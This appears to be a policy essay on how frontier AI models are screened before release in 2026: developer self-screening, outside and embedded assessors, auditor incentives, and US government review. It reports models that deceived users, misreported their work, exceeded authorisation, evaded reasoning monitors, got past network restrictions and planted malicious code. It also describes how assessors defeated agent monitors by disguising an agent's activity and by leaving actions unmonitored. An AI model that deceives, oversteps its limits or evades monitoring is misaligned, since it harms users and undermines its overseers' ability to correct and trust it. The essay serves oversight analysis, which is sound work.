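| Above 18% | Complete hold | Restricted release |

The developer in this example never holds a model back completely. If it restricts one, it either thinks the danger is considerable or has more reason to be careful than in the example. Anthropic had more reason because Mythos was well ahead of the trend in hacking, so it would lose relatively little by waiting, and people could easily have blamed it for an attack that used the first model of its kind. Sceptics also pointed out that the announcement was good advertising.

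In October Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the delay of Mythos among the decisions that had shown the company's good faith. He conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. Mowshowitz, who reports the exchange, accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot through these decisions but thinks other considerations compelled it to make several of them.

About two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general release with extra safeguards. The US government forced the company to withdraw it within days. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but limited its most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

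### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it at the end of September. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, who had taken over as head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

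The fault was partly a side effect of OpenAI's effort to fix "model laziness", in which an agent stops before finishing a hard task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model kept working when it met obstacles but sometimes turned to outside tools when this was unsafe.

This is the clearest recent case of a developer stopping a nearly finished product because of its own tests. However, the developer's interests were close to the public's. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work harms paying customers first, so OpenAI would have borne much of the harm. OpenAI also gave up relatively little, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a much more profitable model that endangered people other than its customers.

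The next release gives some idea of OpenAI's standard for release. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. So OpenAI tolerates some decline in honesty, even though honesty problems had helped lead it to shelve GPT-6.1. Outsiders can't tell how much decline it tolerates without comparable scores for GPT-6.1. Mowshowitz argues that even similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because newer models more often recognise tests.

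### When a rule met a model it would have stopped

OpenAI's framework includes an unusually firm rule that if a model has Critical hacking ability, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the framework would change. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had put on hold. On 1 September it announced that it had rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards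 sufficient, and it released the model two days later.

Whether this broke the rule depends on what "specified" means. OpenAI had publicly described stricter isolation, monitoring and misuse protections, and the framework doesn't say how detailed a standard must be or where it has to appear. OpenAI arguably did what the rule was for, since it stopped the unprotected work, built the protections and then continued. But it wrote the standard in the same few weeks it was testing the model that had to meet it, and the people who judged the result wanted to release the model. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework in preparation.

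Under one of the new rules, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a monitor's most serious kind of alert is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the activity. Soon afterwards, on 20 September, a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

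Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, before any AI model had tested it. The company told Business Insider that its reasons were "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In the terms of the model, d had grown too large. One of the people who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and that the old text said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

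He is right about the text, and this is the main weakness of company frameworks. A promise deters a bad release only if breaking it would hurt the company, and a company that can amend the promise first avoids most of that harm. At OpenAI, changes to the framework go from the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive, just as releases do. Publishing every change at least lets outsiders object. Anthropic's August report, for example, lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

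### What self-screening does well

A developer knows its model better than anyone else because it has every intermediate version, the training data and the engineers who built it. OpenAI's monitors inspect Astra's internal activity at every token, which requires access that ordinary outside testers lack. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covers, which is practical only for whoever runs the computers.

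The developer can also act sooner than a regulator. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of test results, and was restricting work on the model by the next day. A regulator that waited for a finished model and a file of evidence would have learned of the problem later, when changing the training was harder. The developer can repair a model as well as refuse to release it. GPT-6.1 never reached the public, but OpenAI planned to find the cause of its faults and keep working on the underlying model.

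Better evidence can be worth more than better incentives. Return to the strong test that catches 80% of dangerous models and the weak one that catches 40%, and let harm be forty times the benefit. The developer runs the strong test and releases below 25%. A public-spirited outsider releases below 2.5% but may have access only to the weak test. The total gain to society from 1,000 models, measured in units of B, depends on how many are dangerous:

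| Share of models that are dangerous | Developer, strong test | Outsider, weak test | Outsider, strong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +465 | 0 | +465 |
| 10% | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| 20% | −840 | 0 | 0 |

The outsider's weak test never provides enough evidence to justify releasing a model, so society is better off trusting the developer when few models are dangerous. The developer tolerates too much risk, but this does little damage because a model that passes its strong test is usually safe. If 20% of models are dangerous, however, a model that passes still has a 5% chance of being dangerous. The developer releases it anyway, and the losses far exceed the gains.

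In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations. It has since released three models that it rates Critical for hacking, which makes the bottom row harder to dismiss. An outsider with the developer's tests does at least as well as the developer in every row, so the case for self-screening depends heavily on whether a company can share its knowledge and let someone else decide.

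## Outside assessors: access, independence and who pays

A developer can tell outsiders what it knows about a model and still be the one that decides whether to release it. Most outside assessment of frontier models worked this way in 2026.

### Testing, checking and deciding

Outside assessors test models, and some also check the developer's evidence. SecureBio mainly tests models, running biology benchmarks and exploring them by hand. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents this as a way to help developers understand and reduce risks. METR (2026) tested the same model and also did some checking, since OpenAI gave it updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's key safety claims. OpenAI uses a separate term, "methodology reviews", for outside assessments of how it evaluates and interprets risk.

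None of this gave an assessor the power to stop a release. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive makes that decision. The EU's Code of Practice calls for independent outside evaluators, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance, but neither lets the outsider block a release. Private assessors do have that power in some other fields, such as medical device certification in Europe.

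An assessor that cannot veto a release has to persuade the developer or inform the public, and a contract can restrict what it tells the public. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a freer arrangement for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR confidential information for the report and let METR publish it without their approval, though METR left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

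### What each level of access reveals

| What the assessor gets | What it can find | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public service | Harmful requests the model answers, and attacks that beat its safeguards | Abilities hidden behind refusals |
| A version with fewer safeguards, sometimes with its raw reasoning | What the model can do, and how it explains its actions | How well the public safeguards work, and how the developer uses the model itself |
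| Internals, such as versions saved during training, training data and monitoring systems | Bad behaviour that appeared in training and later went out of sight, and gaps in monitoring | Whether staff follow the written procedures |
| Staff and documents | How people actually make decisions, and what worries them | Whatever staff won't discuss and the company withholds |

Versions saved during training are useful to assessors because a finished model may have learned to hide something. While OpenAI was training its o3 model, the share of cases in which the model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. A tester who saw only the final version would not know that the rate had risen or why.

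Monitoring systems are hard to judge from outside. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the monitors that watch the company's internal AI agents. The employee found that changing one software setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems. The employee also found that the monitors missed agents launched by other agents, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

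Documents can mislead an assessor who can't check the evidence behind them. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but that share included some of the most dangerous activity in the company. The monitors that read a model's reasoning did not run on the hacking tests from which its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

Deep access is of limited use without enough time. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They planned to spend two days there but needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's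 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). The investigators also could not query the model involved, and they estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation.

### What a developer can do to its assessor

An assessor is independent to the extent that the developer can't punish it for an unfavourable report. A developer that chooses its assessor can pick a lenient one, and if it also pays the assessor, it can reward leniency. If it can end the contract, it can punish the assessor for unfavourable findings, and if it can edit the report, it can remove them.

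Suppose an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing a client by k, and that client's future business is worth V. A softened report comes to light with probability b, in which case the assessor loses R. Looking only at its own interests, the assessor does better to report honestly when

b · R > k · V

Suppose an assessor has four clients, each worth $10 million in future fees. If an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, reporting honestly costs the assessor $3 million on average. Suppose also that being caught softening a report would cost it all four clients, a loss (R) of $40 million. With a 5% chance of being caught, softening the report costs $2 million on average, so the assessor is better off financially doing it. It is better off reporting honestly if the chance is 20%, because softening the report then costs $8 million on average.

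Many AI assessors are nonprofits whose staff took the job because they worry about AI, so they may report honestly even when it hurts them. But METR and Apollo Research, like the early users of GPT-2, depend on developers for access to unreleased models, so they have something to lose even when developers don't pay them.

### When polluters choose their auditors

Economists have tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

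The existing system had rules against collusion. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify inaccurate auditors. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but taking the measurements properly at a typical plant would have cost about 40,000.

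The researchers randomly put about half the plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

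In the inequality above, random assignment brings k close to zero, the repeat readings raise b, and better pay gives auditors more to lose.

To check how honest audits were under the old system, the researchers also had engineers take repeat readings at some of the other plants, without telling the auditors. For particulates, a major air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit and that 73% were in the narrow band just below it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

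The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come just from using more honest firms. Actual pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also thought the changes depended on one another. For example, higher pay alone would leave plants and auditors free to arrange side payments.

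### When borrowers pay for their ratings

Credit ratings raise the same problem in a market with much larger clients. A company that wants to borrow by selling bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay, and investors rely on that rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this arrangement affects ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of securities built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the difference between their ratings predicted later downgrades.

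This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because nobody assigned the payment system at random, and the two agencies may have differed in other ways. But Griffin and Tang's result is directly relevant to AI assessors because it suggests that an organisation can know enough to judge correctly and still sell a more favourable opinion.

Reforms have mostly kept the basic arrangement. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront. A borrower could then no longer withhold the fee if it disliked the rating, but it could still choose the agency. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and the financial crisis, American laws restricted the other services that auditors and rating agencies could sell to their clients. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors'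 incentives.

### Few assessors and few clients

An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year. An AI assessor might have four or five developers as clients. If clients are equally valuable and an assessor caught softening a report loses all n of them, the earlier condition simplifies to

b > k / n

If k is 30%, a 2% chance of being caught gives an assessor with 15 clients a reason to be honest. The chance must be 7.5% for an assessor with four clients and 30% for one that works for a single developer. Gujarat's auditors cheated despite having many clients, presumably because the regulator barely looked at their reports.

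The scarcity of assessors gives them some protection against dismissal, because a developer that dropped METR would have trouble finding an equally credible replacement, and people would notice. A developer can more easily keep the assessor and narrow its work, which outsiders may not notice unless the assessor is free to describe what it could not examine.

Repeat checks could work even better for a model's test scores than for pollution, because a second team can run the same test on an exact copy of the model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. An assessor's judgement that a safety case is convincing, or its account of an interview, is harder to check because there is no independent measurement to compare it with.

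Cleaner air in Gujarat also depended on a regulator that acted on bad reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. A private AI assessor reports mainly to the developer, so making its reports more honest might have less effect. There are too few developers for a similar experiment, though researchers could randomise which tests get a second team.

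### Working inside the developer

METR spent three weeks at Anthropic on the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's systems, in which outsiders do the assessment from inside the company. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessors have the same access as staff who do similar work, and that the developer grant further requests unless it can give a specific reason to refuse. They want assessors there continuously, because a report on monitoring goes out of date when the developer changes its systems. American regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

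The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it disliked it, and the assessors would tell readers whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious or unresolved problems would go to a senior safety employee, then to the board, and eventually to a government body if the developer still did not act.

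Embedding outside assessors at the developer would improve the evidence for a release decision but leave the decision with the developer. The proposal focuses on risks from internal use, on the grounds that testers can usually assess a finished model without being embedded. Internal use comes before most release gates, so embedded assessors could find a problem while the developer is still training the model.

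Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in 2026 to host an outside team with "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. He proposed limits on redaction similar to those above. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September.

OpenAI had already tried a version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards,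 but they had not verified this.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz sets out most of the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Extent | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding because it is unfavourable |
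| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first; a broader review of monitoring still to be agreed | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Findings, except results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

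Apollo's four months are a large improvement on the three days it had with GPT-6 Astra. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will provide code, training data and intermediate versions of models. But OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and it selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation only if it confirms it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement, and it does make it harder for OpenAI to quietly narrow what Apollo can assess.

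Critics replied that an ordinary employee has much more access than this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. Nightingale researchers warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

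OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't explain why the terms fall so far short of what Altman promised two months earlier.

The scope of the assessments worries me more than the missing Slack messages. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce's planned second assessment comes closer to covering the release decision, because OpenAI intends to share how test results inform that decision.

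Staff may also be reluctant to talk to assessors. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees could reasonably become more careful about what they tell an assessor.

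Goodfire is helping OpenAI debug its models, which is useful but closer to consulting than to auditing. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Accountants would be wary of an auditor in that position because its client might become its owner.

Under its earlier terms, OpenAI offered outside testers money or free computing regardless of their results, according to a summary by Stan Ventures. This resembles the rating agencies' upfront fees. It stops a developer from paying only for favorable results, but the developer still chooses which testers to invite back.

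### The White House Accord

The United States government has since asked the largest AI companies to hire auditors, without legally requiring it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone else. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

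The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on some with the administration. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

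Having the auditor report to a board committee is better than having it report to the managers who want to launch a model. But each company still hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did, and may do so a month before the minimum standards exist. The auditor could then spend its first months checking controls against the company's own written rules. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro, so narrow pilots could become the template for other companies.

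### A common fund and assigned auditors

Under a system based on the Gujarat design, the six companies would instead pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computation. An independent body would run the fund, set the fees and assign assessors, and a second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests. A developer could not reward a favorable report with more work or save money by asking for a less thorough audit.

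Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. A team of six assessors, the size of Apollo's, at each of the six companies would take 36 people, and the repeat tests might need another seven. At $1 million a person, the fund would cost $43 million a year. Even if each company earned only $500 million a year, the revenue at which California's heavier duties begin, that would be less than 1.5% of their combined revenue.

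Finding 43 qualified people would be much harder. Charnock and colleagues warn that embedded work may draw staff away from testing models before release. Assessors also specialise, so a random draw could send biologists to inspect monitoring software. The body could instead draw at random from those qualified for each task, but where only one or two organisations qualify, the developer will know who is coming. Each new team would also have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. It may be better to leave one team in place and rotate only the people who repeat its tests.

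The developers' main objection is security. An assessor who has read the training code could take what they learned to a rival, and assessors working on site may overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, supervised access and a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. They argue that strict enough rules could make an assessor less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to move directly to a rival. Working on site can also be safer than remote testing, which requires the developer to make its models accessible over the internet.

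Security concerns justify giving developers some say over which assessors get access. Countries can refuse individual nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets, so there is good precedent for OpenAI approving the members of an assessment team. A fund could let a developer reject a particular assessor for a stated security reason, while the independent body chooses the replacement.

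Even with a common fund, the developer would still control access. As long as admission is voluntary, a developer can threaten to withdraw from the scheme when a report is unfavourable. A developer that joins also takes on legal risks that its rivals avoid by staying out, since a court may demand the assessor's findings, as one did when it ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If the law required developers to admit assessors, they could no longer threaten to withdraw, and their rivals could no longer avoid the legal risks by staying out.

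## United States government review of new models in 2026

At the start of 2026, US officials tested frontier models when developers agreed. By July, OpenAI was waiting for the government's approval before releasing a model to the public, although Congress had passed no law requiring this.

### Testing by agreement

CAISI's first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. According to MeriTalk, it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments.

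The new agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CAISI had no power to stop a release. If a developer ignored its findings, CAISI could at most publish them.

CAISI's position within the government was already weak. In April the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. In May it told CAISI to take down the announcement of the new agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security, and a presidential order soon gave the main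 role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence.

### Executive Order 14409

An early draft of that order would have given the government 90 days to review each new model. President Trump postponed the signing in May, hours before it was due, because he disliked parts of the order and worried about competition with China (CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*). The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. OpenAI later replaced GPT-6 Astra after about ten weeks, so a 90-day review could have lasted longer than a model remained the company's newest.

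The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". A developer can ask about a model that it is still building.
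3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that is poor at hacking would escape review even if it could help somebody make a pathogen. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long they may have it before the public does.

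Developers take part voluntarily. The order states that nothing in its section on the new process authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That disclaimer applies only to the new process, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

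Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

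Researchers at Amazon then found a way around them. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Their report reached the administration. On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off access for everyone.

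Anthropic complied but disputed the evidence. The letter did not explain the security concern, and officials had described the bypass to the company only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every other model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic also argued that no developer could launch a frontier model if one narrow bypass were enough to recall it, because nobody knows how to make safeguards that resist every attack.

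Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, made most of the government's case for the order. When a House committee member asked him in July about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed, according to the Atlantic Council.

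There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking ability, and Amazon had found at least one gap in them. Officials could not know that evening whether somebody would soon find a wider one. A pause of a few days does much less harm than an attack on a power grid, and the government may know things about foreign intelligence services that Anthropic does not. The administration cited possible misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

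On the public evidence, though, the withdrawal looks like a false hold. Attackers could have got the same help from models already on sale, as more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders pointed out in an open letter. Kessler said that assessing models was CAISI's job, but Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. This is Anthropic's account of their opinion, and even strong safeguards can leave too much risk. Still, it is unclear whose assessment Lutnick relied on.

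The nationality rule was also poorly suited to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to apply it, the rule would have blocked legitimate foreign users, such as a hospital in Germany, while still allowing access to a criminal in Ohio. BIS used nationality as the test because export law regulates access by foreigners.

### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and to its own foreign employees. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often.

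According to Sobhan, Lutnick's letter said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added, without setting a time limit, that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside the government's testers, and supply computing power for the tests. This should improve the tests, but it also makes the government partly dependent on the company it is reviewing, which could matter in a dispute about how much testing is enough.

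Anthropic started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A government could use the scale to distinguish a fault that the developer should fix from one that justifies a recall, though it would need to do some of the scoring itself.

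### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman told users this was "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone at once. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026).

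OpenAI had no legal duty to wait those 12 days. The framework called for in the June order did not yet exist and would be voluntary. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor forced to withdraw its best product. Suppose a forced withdrawal lasts 19 days and costs a company five times as much per day as a delayed launch, because customers already rely on the model. A developer is then better off accepting a 12-day delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a 13% chance of a forced withdrawal. Kessler encouraged this sort of calculation when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

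The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps together amount to one. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries that one president can decide who gets a powerful model, and when, without explaining himself. He could, for example, call the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Among business analysts, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

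The White House said it finished the framework on 1 August, but it has kept the text secret. Semafor reported that the White House previewed the framework to a select group of technology companies, and that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for its publication. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the rules, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

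Soon after the June order, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, so outsiders lost another source of evidence. In November CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent head and was publishing nothing.

In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI.

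The American reason is understandable, since a model that finds flaws in government software is dangerous in anyone's hands until the flaws are fixed. But the request could weaken the evidence for release. AISI caught GPT-6 Astra planting malicious code in a simulation, after OpenAI's own trap had found nothing. If AISI must wait for the Americans to finish, it will have less time, or none, to test the model before launch.

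### How the arrangement works as a gate

The NSA's threshold determines which models are covered, but no public document explains what evidence the government needs before it is content to see a covered model released. Some secrecy is justified, because a developer could train its model to do well on a published test, and a hostile state could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long handled this by publishing thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government keeps its assessment methods classified. A similar threshold for hacking ability would let a developer tell whether to plan for a review.

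The criteria for trusted partners are also secret. De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 organisations have access. Access lets a bank repair its software before attackers get similar tools, but a bank that asks to join has no published rule to cite.

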